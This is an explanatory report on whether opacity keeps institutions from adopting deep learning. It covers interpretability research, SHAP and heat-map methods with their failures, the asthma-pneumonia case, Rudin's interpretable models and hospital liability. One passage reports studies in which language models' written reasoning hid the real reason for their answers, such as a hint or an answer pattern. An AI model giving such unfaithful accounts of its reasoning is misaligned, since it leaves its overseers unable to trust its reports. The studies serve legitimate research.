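# Transparency and the adoption of deep learning in health, policing, transport and education

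## What transparency means and what the claim says

Deep learning is a way of building software by training it on examples instead of writing rules for it. Hospitals use it to read scans, police forces to match faces, car companies to steer without a driver, and schools to mark essays or flag suspected cheating. In all four fields, people have argued since the mid-2010s about the same drawback, which is that the finished software gives an answer without a reason, and often even its makers cannot explain the answer. Many conclude that institutions will not, or should not, adopt deep learning until it is transparent, meaning that somebody can see and check how it works. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by transparency, and on whether they are making a prediction or a demand.

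### Why the weights are not reasons

A deep learning system is a neural network: a large number of small units of arithmetic, stacked in layers, each layer passing numbers to the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the total through a simple fixed function f (one common choice turns every negative total into zero):

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

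A network that reads chest X-rays takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs, for example, a probability of pneumonia. During training, a program runs an X-ray with a known diagnosis through the network, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this with many thousands of images. Engineers choose the design and the training data, but typically not the value of any particular weight. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* puts this at the root of the "black box problem". If an X-ray has 224 by 224 pixels and each of 1,000 units in the first layer takes in every pixel, that layer alone has about 50 million weights.

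Size is only part of why the X-ray network is hard to understand. A credit score also multiplies facts by weights, but each weight applies to a named fact, such as a late payment, so the lender can tell the customer how many points it took off. A weight deep inside the X-ray network multiplies the output of an unnamed unit, and its effect on the answer depends on what thousands of other units do with the same image. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that researchers know the exact arithmetic of a trained network but not why it produces the behaviour they see.

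Researchers now dispute how far this still holds. Most long thought that single units mix unrelated things, and the usual example was a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, estimates that roughly 90% of units in one open language model have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative outputs separately. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could make sense of about 1.7%. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that short descriptions fit units well and that the units' behaviour is predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone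 and Dunlap, 2026), published the same month, found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

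Even if Cammarata is right, a clinician could not yet use a model's weights to explain a diagnosis. One unit that Shone and Dunlap examined adds the name "John" both when the topic is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit's role is clear, but knowing it does not explain any particular answer. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. A list of what each part does is a real advance, but explaining one patient's result would also require showing how the parts combined in that case. Cammarata concedes that the role of combinations remains open.

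### Three sources of opacity

Complexity is one of several things that keep people from seeing how a system works. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'*, which Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) discusses, distinguishes three sources of opacity that the phrase "black box" covers.

Technical complexity is the source described above. The X-ray network stays opaque even to an engineer who holds every weight and every training image.

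Corporate or government secrecy is a decision to withhold information about a system. For example, some American courts consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. COMPAS is a formula, not a deep network, and its vendor keeps the formula secret.

Opacity that results from a lack of expertise depends on the audience. If a city published the complete source code of the program that allots school places, most parents still would not understand it, because reading code is a specialised skill.

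Only technical complexity is special to deep learning, and even that only mostly, since von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, treats deep learning as the standard case but notes that other forms of machine learning can be opaque too. Secrecy and lack of expertise would trouble a court or a school just as much if the software were a spreadsheet. The remedies also differ. A contract or a statute can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a defendant's lack of training, but neither makes the X-ray network any simpler. So when a hospital or a police force turns down a "black box", one can conclude little about deep learning without knowing which of these problems it had in mind.

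### Five kinds of transparency

In this report, transparency means any information that lets people other than the developer learn that a system is used, how it was built, how it performs or why it gave a result. This definition is deliberately broad and covers five quite different things.

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. One example is a stroke-risk checklist that adds points for age, blood pressure and earlier strokes. A doctor can work out the total on paper and see what would have changed it.

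An *explanation* is an after-the-fact account of why an opaque model gave a particular output. A common form is a heat map laid over an X-ray, with bright patches marking the areas that most affected the result. Hall and Ordish (2020) warn in *Black box medicine and transparency* that such accounts approximate the underlying model and are sometimes partial. The heat map comes from a second calculation about the network, so it can look reasonable and still be wrong about the network.

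*Documentation* is a written record of a system's purpose, training data, tests and limits. Developers often call it a model card. A useful one for the X-ray network would state which hospitals the images came from and how well the network performed on children.

*Disclosure of use* means telling the people affected that an AI system was used in making a decision or writing a text. For example, a clinic might tell a patient by letter that software analyzed the scan before the radiologist read it.

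*Outcome data* are published records of what a system did in use, such as errors, crashes or overturned decisions. An example is a transport regulator's public list of collisions involving driverless cars.

Validation means testing a system's accuracy on cases it was not trained on, ideally in the setting where it will be used. It is not itself a kind of transparency, because a company can validate a product thoroughly and show nobody the results. If the company publishes the results, they become part of the documentation.

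A developer could supply documentation, disclosure of use and outcome data for a network that nobody can interpret, because none of these requires understanding the weights. The word "transparency" can refer to these or to interpretability, so people who demand it before adoption may be asking for something cheap and available or for something researchers are still trying to invent.

Publishing information also does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in the ethics volume of *Black box medicine and transparency*, take this point from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that transparency only requires someone to disclose information, not that the information be relevant to its readers or that they can follow it.

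### Who needs which

Ordish and colleagues listed the audiences for explanations in health care and what each one wants them for, and concluded that no single explanation is likely to serve them all. The table draws on their list for the clinician, buyer, regulator and patient. The rows for the defendant and the pupil apply the same reasoning to courts and schools.

| Who | What they need to find out | What is most likely to help |
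| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | Whether the result fits the patient in the room | An explanation of that result; documentation of the patients in the tests |
| Buyer | Whether the system will work here and repay its cost | Documentation with local validation; outcome data from earlier buyers |
| Regulator | Whether the system is safe and effective | Documentation and outcome data; sometimes an interpretable model |
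| Defendant | Whether the score is wrong, and how to show it | Disclosure of use, then an interpretable model or a precise explanation |
| Patient | Whether software took part, and what its result means for treatment | Disclosure of use; an explanation in ordinary words |
| Pupil | Why this grade or accusation and not another | Disclosure of use; an explanation specific enough to dispute |

The defendant and the pupil depend most on contestability, which is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. This requires information, but information alone isn't enough. A pupil who knows exactly how a program arrived at a grade still can't contest it if there is nobody to appeal to.

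An explanation of software can also fail by answering a different question from the one the person meant. Ordish and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willy Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks over other targets. Similarly, a heat map may show why the network's output was "pneumonia" and not "healthy" when the doctor wanted to know why it was not "heart failure".

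In practice, the people in the table have not benefited most from explanation techniques. Brookings describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used these techniques, based on roughly 30 interviews. Most used them internally to help engineers check their own models for mistakes. This is useful because it can reveal that a model relies on an accidental feature of its training images, but it gives no information to anyone outside the developer, so it does not count as transparency in the sense used here.

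### Where the claim came from

The idea that opacity keeps people from using deep learning took shape in the second half of the 2010s. DARPA, the American military's research agency, made explainable AI a major research focus from 2016, aiming for systems that users could understand and trust to the right degree. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which came into force in 2018, led to a long argument about whether it contained a "right to explanation". Hall and Ordish judged the regulation no panacea, because several of the rights it grants can be met with little or no explanation of a model and it allows restrictions for trade secrets. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission made transparency a requirement of trustworthy AI and divided it into traceability, explainability and communication, which correspond fairly closely to documentation, explanations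 and disclosure of use.

Much of this writing started from a worry about trust. Ordish and colleagues cite a survey by the law firm Baker McKenzie in which 47% of consumers trusted digital health products overall and only 7% trusted algorithmic diagnosis tools. But consumers do not buy hospital software, and the low figure does not show what would increase their trust. Ordish and colleagues thought the usual remedy, more transparency, had been proposed too quickly.

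### A prediction and a demand

The factual version of the claim is a prediction that institutions will not adopt deep learning without transparency. Read strictly, it would be refuted by a few clear cases of hospitals, police forces, regulators or schools knowingly adopting systems whose workings they cannot see. Hall and Ordish make the more modest claim that opacity may slow uptake if it undermines trust. One could test this by comparing tools of similar accuracy and price that differ in how much they reveal. If the opaque ones sold just as well, that would be evidence against the modest version too. Refusals support either version only where opacity was the reason, since institutions also reject products because of cost, poor results or fear of liability.

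Transparency could be a precondition for adoption without guaranteeing it. In 2020, pupils in England protested after learning that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly from their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. They objected because they understood the method well enough. The episode is evidence against the idea that transparency alone brings acceptance, though it doesn't show whether institutions adopt systems without transparency.

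"Adoption" also has two meanings: an institution buys or permits a system, or its staff use it. Either can happen without the other. A hospital may pay for a tool that its radiologists ignore, and teachers may use a chatbot that their school never approved. A purchasing committee reads documentation, but a doctor at the end of a shift mostly does not. An explanation can even be a burden for the doctor, because opening and reading it adds friction, meaning any extra step, delay or effort between a request and its result. High use is not always good, since some of it may be overreliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Evidence about contracts is therefore a poor guide to daily practice, and the factual version of the claim could be true for only one kind of adoption.

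The moral version of the claim is that institutions should not adopt deep learning without transparency, whatever they do in practice. Sales figures cannot refute it, because if every hospital bought opaque tools, a supporter would conclude that every hospital was acting wrongly. Von Eschenbach gives this version a philosophical basis, arguing that transparency is a necessary condition for trust and eventually for judging an AI system trustworthy. But von Eschenbach also thinks that techniques for opening the black box have so far done little for most observers, and that it would be more fruitful to make the people and institutions around the system more trustworthy.

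Two kinds of evidence would weaken the demand for transparency. The first would show that transparency does not achieve what its supporters want, for instance that doctors catch no more errors with explanations than without, or that defendants who receive explanations win no more challenges. The second would show that people fare better under an opaque but well-validated system than under the available alternative, usually a human professional. Hall and Ordish point out that professionals are partly black boxes themselves, though one can at least question them. Neither kind of evidence will persuade supporters who believe people are owed a reason regardless of results, and the disagreement is then about ethics. But most supporters appeal to results, above all safety, so it matters a great deal to them whether tested accuracy could be enough.

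## Explanations or proven performance

People who accept tested accuracy in place of an explanation give up whatever the explanation would have provided. Software produces explanations through calculations simple enough to do by hand on a small example.

### Sharing out a prediction

One common kind of explanation divides a prediction among the inputs behind it, called features, such as the patient's age. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes how SHAP, a popular tool of this kind, computes how much each feature contributes to the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

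Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack from age and a blood test. The estimate is 10% with neither feature known, which is the average for all patients. It is 20% with age alone, 30% with the test alone, and 50% with both. The full estimate is 40 points above average, and the problem is how to divide those points between age and the blood test.

The order matters. If age comes first, it adds 10 points (from 10% to 20%). If it comes after the test, it adds 20 (from 30% to 50%). Shapley's rule takes the average over every possible order, which gives age 15 points. The test adds 20 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so it gets 25. The shares add up to 40, as they always do under this rule. For any number of features n, the share of feature i is:

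φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a group of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the prediction when only those features are known. The sum runs over every such group. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the group, and the first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With two features, each fraction is ½:

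φ(age) = ½ (20 − 10) + ½ (50 − 30) = 15

φ(test) = ½ (30 − 10) + ½ (50 − 20) = 25

Age alone adds 10 points and the test alone adds 20, but together they add 40, so 10 points come from the combination. The formula gives half of these to each feature, so age gets 15 and the test gets 25. A doctor might want to know that the test result matters more in a patient of this age, but can't tell this from those two figures alone.

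In practice, the figures are also usually estimates. A model with 46 features has 2⁴⁶ possible groups of features, or about 70 trillion, so the software typically tries only a sample. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. Some of the patients this creates could not exist, such as a pregnant 80-year-old.

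Even a perfectly calculated explanation would describe the model, not the disease. If the model relies on a false pattern, an accurate explanation will assign points to that pattern.

### Heat maps

In an X-ray the features are pixels, and nobody could use a list of 50,000 values, so the software displays them as a picture. The simplest heat map shows, for each pixel, how much the network's score for pneumonia would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, its value on the map is 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.2. This is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the score and x is the pixel's brightness. The software calculates every gradient in one pass backwards through the network and colours the pixels that have the largest gradients.

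Gradients can miss the feature that produced a score. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a patch of lung in an X-ray brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1 however bright the patch gets. If the patch has a brightness of 0.8, making it slightly brighter doesn't change the score, so its gradient is zero and the map leaves it dark, even though the patch is the whole reason for the score. A method called integrated gradients starts instead from a blank image, turns up the brightness in small steps and adds up the effects on the score, so it credits the patch with the full 1 point. Another method, Grad-CAM, computes gradients for one of the network's last layers, whose numbers describe regions rather than single pixels, so its maps highlight blurry areas.

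These methods locate the influential parts of an image, but none shows what the network did with them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky for which the "Siberian husky" heat map looks essentially the same as the "transverse flute" heat map. Someone who saw only the husky map would think it explained why the network identified a dog.

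### How explanations fail

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a simple test of whether a heat map depends on the network at all. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and redrew the map after each step. A network with random weights can no longer recognise a bird, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change completely.

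The pictures produced by plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values while working back through the network, produced almost the same picture even when every weight was random, as did a version of Grad-CAM that uses it. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values changed greatly, but the bird's outline stayed visible, so a person judging by eye could easily have missed the difference.

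In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the digit had determined the answer. They also ran an edge detector, a standard filter that traces outlines without a trained network, and its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. A radiologist who sees a map neatly trace a lung may be seeing only the lung's outline.

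*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. Maps from some newer image models, such as the one in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), also change a great deal when the models' weights are scrambled. But passing only shows that a map depends on the weights. It is harder to check whether the map describes their effect correctly, because nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

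Comparing saliency maps with human judgement doesn't show whether the maps represent the network accurately. *Solving the 'black box'*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports a study in which Grad-CAM maps were worse than people at locating findings on chest X-rays, especially small or complex-shaped ones. The maps may have misrepresented the network, or they may have shown correctly that it relied on the wrong pixels.

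Partial dependence plots can also mislead, and a developer can make them do so deliberately. Insurers use these plots to show how a model's average prediction varies with one feature, such as the driver's age. To get the value for age 20, the software changes every customer's age to 20, leaves the rest of each record alone and averages the predictions. Huang and Hooker, writing for the Wharton School, point out that this creates imaginary customers who resemble almost no real ones, such as a young driver with decades of experience. A developer can change the plot by changing the model's predictions for these imaginary customers, without affecting the predictions for real ones.

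In an invented example, half of an insurer's customers are 20-year-olds who have driven for two years, and the other half are 60-year-olds who have driven for 40.

| Age | Price with 2 years' driving | Price with 40 years' driving | Average shown on the plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $900 | $100 (nobody) | $500 |
| 60 | $500 (nobody) | $500 | $500 |

A plot can show that age has no effect on an insurance model's prices even when real customers' prices depend on their age. In 2025, Huang, Hooker and a third author altered a claims model so that its plot became neutral on age while its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same. They recommend checking the model's results for real groups of customers, which requires no plot. Shapley software that fills gaps with other people's data has a similar weakness.

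An explanation can also reproduce a model's answers but misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. In American data both are correlated with race, so a second model could approximate the first fairly well with a rule about race. The resulting explanation would be that somebody was "predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the original model never used race. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS. A defendant who contested the score on that basis would be challenging a calculation that the software might not make.

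A language model can write out its reasoning in plain English, but the text is not a record of the calculation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions whose answer was always (A). The models then favoured (A) on new questions, and their written reasoning supported it without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic researchers ran a related test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. When a hint in the question changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse, so a school or hospital would need results for the model it uses.

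Research on the calculations inside networks could eventually help a hospital audit a product before buying it. If an engineer found a unit that responds to the make of the X-ray machine, they could switch it off, rerun the test images and see what changed. This would be better evidence than a picture because it would be an experiment on the network. But the 2026 findings on single units mostly concern language models, not the image networks that hospitals buy, and the method requires weights that a vendor may refuse to share. A court also needs an account of why a particular defendant got a particular result, in a form that the other side's expert can check. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that such an account would have to combine many small effects, and there is no accepted way to do this or to estimate how often the account would be wrong.

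### The asthma rule

The best-known case for interpretable models comes from a project in which researchers rejected their most accurate models. In the mid-1990s, they compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

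The project chose logistic regression anyway because, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), another system in the comparison, which learned simple rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma actually raises that risk, but the rule matched the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home.

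The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they feared patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care, and nobody could look through a network for a rule about pregnancy. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but there the researchers could see the weight and change it. Opacity clearly led to a refusal here, although the project decided against a clinical trial, not a purchase.

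Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and tried to get accuracy and interpretability together. Their model adds up curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the patient's probability of death, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how risk changes with one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a small grid showing how it changes with a pair of features. The function g converts the probability into a score (the logarithm of the odds) so that the terms can be added. A doctor can print out every curve. An average patient has a score of about −2.2, or a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point, raising that patient's risk to at least about 23%.

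The asthma pattern appeared again, and an expert could delete or redraw the term. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The original project had missed both patterns. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the interpretable model came close to matching them.

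Ordinary validation would not have caught a network's reliance on the asthma pattern, because the test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and done well. In a talk, Caruana (2017) said that a model trained on a million patients would not be safe to use even if it reached an AUC of 0.95 on test data, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

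People who put performance first can read the case differently. The model correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and the mistake was using it to decide who should get that care. Good documentation of the training data might have been warning enough, and a Shapley explanation of the network would probably have revealed the pattern too. The researchers recognised the rule as wrong because any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, but they might well have missed a false rule that sounded plausible. Whether experts find more errors by reading a model or by testing it in the right conditions is an empirical question that one famous case doesn't settle.

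### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, interpretable models usually perform about as well as opaque ones if the data are prepared with care. If this is right, organisations rarely have to choose between accuracy and a model that people can read directly. Rudin also argues that explanations of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. On this view, an organisation that needs to know how a decision was made should use an interpretable model. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would make sellers of opaque models report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

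Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced three rules from data on Broward County, Florida, that predict arrest within two years about equally well:

- Predict arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.

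For everyone else the prediction is no arrest. CORELS looks for the list of rules that makes this total as small as possible:

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Short lists also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

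The comparison counts against COMPAS but is weak evidence about deep learning, since experts designed the COMPAS formula by hand. Rudin says the formula would be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved performance significantly. But this project, like COMPAS, mostly used features with plain meanings, such as the age of a cable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage with images, and argues only that engineers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

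Later work on tabular data mostly supports Rudin, with exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that performed as well as the opaque models on some datasets and slightly worse on others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the sparsest model take significantly longer to train, so interpretability can add training time even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ranked models for iron deficiency screening. Only one of the top eight had a documented interpretability mechanism, and it was not one of the two tied for first. However, the ranking is based on a points system and doesn't show how patients would fare.

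For other kinds of data the premise is weaker. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that simple models cannot adequately represent many interesting real problems. *No silver bullet* adds that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. Caruana and colleagues' own work shows the difficulty, because they also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. To make it understandable, they showed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. Each term is exact, unlike a heat map, but no doctor could follow the whole model from input to output.

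The evidence for Rudin's premise is good when the data are tables with meaningful columns. But hospitals, police forces and car companies most want deep learning for scans, faces and road scenes, which are not data of this kind.

### The case for tested performance

The philosopher Alex John London considers a choice that Rudin thinks rarely arises, between an interpretable model and a more accurate opaque one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) set out his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before disagreeing with it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. They were justified in prescribing these drugs because there was evidence that they helped. Using a less accurate model, however, means missing more diagnoses. In a screening programme with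 1,000 cancers, a model that finds 90% of them misses 50 more than one that finds 95%. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models, without assurance of some other benefit to patients, is "simply a lethal prejudice".

Convincing explanations have also turned out to be wrong in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

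Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar position in 2021 by examining the failures of explanation techniques. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring report that Ghassemi and colleagues argued that explaining how a model reached its answer doesn't show that a doctor should believe it. They wanted thorough validation in many different populations, with evidence that patients do better. Ghassemi and colleagues agree with Rudin that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but they want to test those models, whereas Rudin wants to replace them.

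The comparison with drugs depends on how well the systems are tested. A new drug normally has to pass trials that measure what happens to patients, whereas a developer can produce an impressive accuracy figure from stored images. A pill is also the same in every hospital, but a network may do much worse with a different X-ray machine, and one widely used sepsis alert did much worse in independent testing than its vendor had reported. Rudin mentions a network that had picked up on the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine rather than the state of the lungs. London's supporters can accept these points and ask for approval only for the specific tasks and settings in which a system has passed proper trials. This position is strong, but it requires much more than showing that a model is accurate.

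### From accuracy to benefit

In their reply, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard dispute the assumption that an accurate model will make patients healthier. Doctors decide whether to act on the model's advice, and they don't respond to software as they would to a colleague. People often keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that this is more likely when the algorithm seems opaque.

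Some invented numbers show how the argument could work. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque model is right 95% of the time, but they follow it in only half of cases. An interpretable model is right 90% of the time, and they follow it in nine cases out of ten. If they ignore each model at random, the results are:

Opaque model: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

Interpretable model: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%

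The less accurate model does more good here. If doctors followed both models equally often, the more accurate one would do more good, and London would be right. The better choice therefore depends on how doctors behave with each kind of model, which is again an empirical question. Trials that gave doctors explanations have had mixed results.

The Monash paper also questions whether doctors always want maximum accuracy. It cites a study in which one participant said that software that marks suspicious areas for a pathologist to examine didn't have to be very accurate. If enough doctors prefer systems they understand, developers have a practical reason to supply them, even if the preference is a prejudice, because a tool helps nobody if doctors reject it. This supports the prediction that opacity slows adoption, but it doesn't show that anyone is entitled to transparency. Patients may see this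 differently. In a citizens' jury study that the paper mentions, participants were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings.

One weakness of the Monash defence is that it uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. A heat map that barely depends on the network might make doctors follow a model more readily, but this extra trust would be worth having only if the model deserved it. Two years later, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend imperfect explanations on the ground that people manage with them all the time. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false. They argue that an explanation is useful if it lets a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs, even if it doesn't reproduce the calculation.

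They also illustrate the limits of this with a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when the real reason is fear of losing status. The budget may be a good reason, but finding the money won't change the decision. A loan applicant or a pupil who acts on an unfaithful explanation could similarly waste their effort. An approximate explanation may be good enough for a doctor deciding whether to look again at a scan, but someone trying to get a decision changed needs to know the factors that produced it.

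Some of the dispute is moral rather than empirical. Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, point out that a system that recommends chemotherapy may favour a longer life over a more comfortable one without anyone having asked the patient. Better accuracy doesn't help, since the patient may reject the system's goal. Documentation could disclose that goal without making the network interpretable, and a doctor could then discuss it with the patient. But Quinn and colleagues also want patients to be able to discuss the reasoning behind a recommendation. The weight of this moral demand may depend on whether a doctor still makes the decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against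 every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

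## Hospitals: who answers for an opaque tool

Doctors still make most decisions in hospitals, and they are the ones patients can sue if a decision turns out badly. People who expect opacity to keep deep learning out of medicine often start from this fact, because someone who has to answer for a decision has good reason to refuse advice that nobody can explain.

### From opacity to refusal

Suppose a network rates a chest X-ray as probable pneumonia but gives only a probability, and the doctor can't see anything wrong. If the doctor prescribes antibiotics and the patient turns out to have heart failure, "the software recommended it" is a poor defence. If the doctor ignores the network and the patient does have pneumonia, the patient's lawyer will ask why. A colleague who had read the same X-ray could point to a patch of lung, and the doctor could agree or disagree and write down the reason.

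*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 Americans who work in or study medicine, law, journalism and public services. One of the six from medicine said doctors carry expensive insurance because they are liable for their patients. This interviewee did not want to take instructions from an algorithm's makers "unless they're going to take the liability away". Another interviewee said clinicians wonder who would be liable: the programmer, the company, the hospital that bought the tool, or the doctor at the end of the process.

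Hospitals also face legal risk from the AI tools they use. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the health lawyer Alaap Shah points out that laws written before AI still apply to it, and the article adds that a tool that influenced a doctor may become relevant in a malpractice case. If the product is closed, the doctor and the hospital have to answer to the patient without the information the vendor has about the tool.

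Opacity can also hide the cases that a tool is unfit for. A radiologist who rarely sees children's X-rays can say so, but a network trained only on adults will produce a probability for a child just as it does for an adult. One interviewee told Yu and Talwalkar that clinicians find it hard to judge which models are good. Documentation of the training images would show that they included no children.

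The doctor then has to justify the advice to the patient. Being told "the program rates your risk as high" doesn't much help a patient decide whether to have an operation, particularly if they care about something the program doesn't measure. The same interviewee said the option that looks best objectively may be worse for a particular patient.

Cerrato and Halamka, who work at Mayo Clinic Platform, conclude in *We Need to Open Up the AI Black Box* that developers must explain their algorithms in plain clinical English if they want doctors to use them. They cite a survey in which 88% of New Zealand physicians were more likely to trust an algorithm that gave an understandable explanation. But they also acknowledge that doctors routinely use risk scores without examining the mathematics, such as a stroke-risk checklist and FRAX, which estimates a patient's chance of breaking a bone within ten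 years. Doctors trust these scores because bodies they respect, such as the American Heart Association, recommend them. Such a recommendation probably also helps with liability, since a doctor can cite it when challenged.

A doctor may accept a tool without understanding it if somebody trustworthy has checked it. In many hospitals a committee does this, and it has to decide whether a product will work on the hospital's own patients. If the vendor shares little information and the hospital has no test data, the committee can't tell, but many hospitals have bought products anyway.

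### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise in time. More than half of American hospitals use medical-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a program that scored every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

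*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the program as a logistic regression, not a deep learning model. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s chose that kind of model because they could read its weights, but this one was opaque because Epic kept it secret. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, Epic called the model a trade secret, released no peer-reviewed studies of its accuracy and paid various hospitals up to $1 million each to adopt it. If that is right, the number of buyers is weak evidence of how much hospitals trusted the product.

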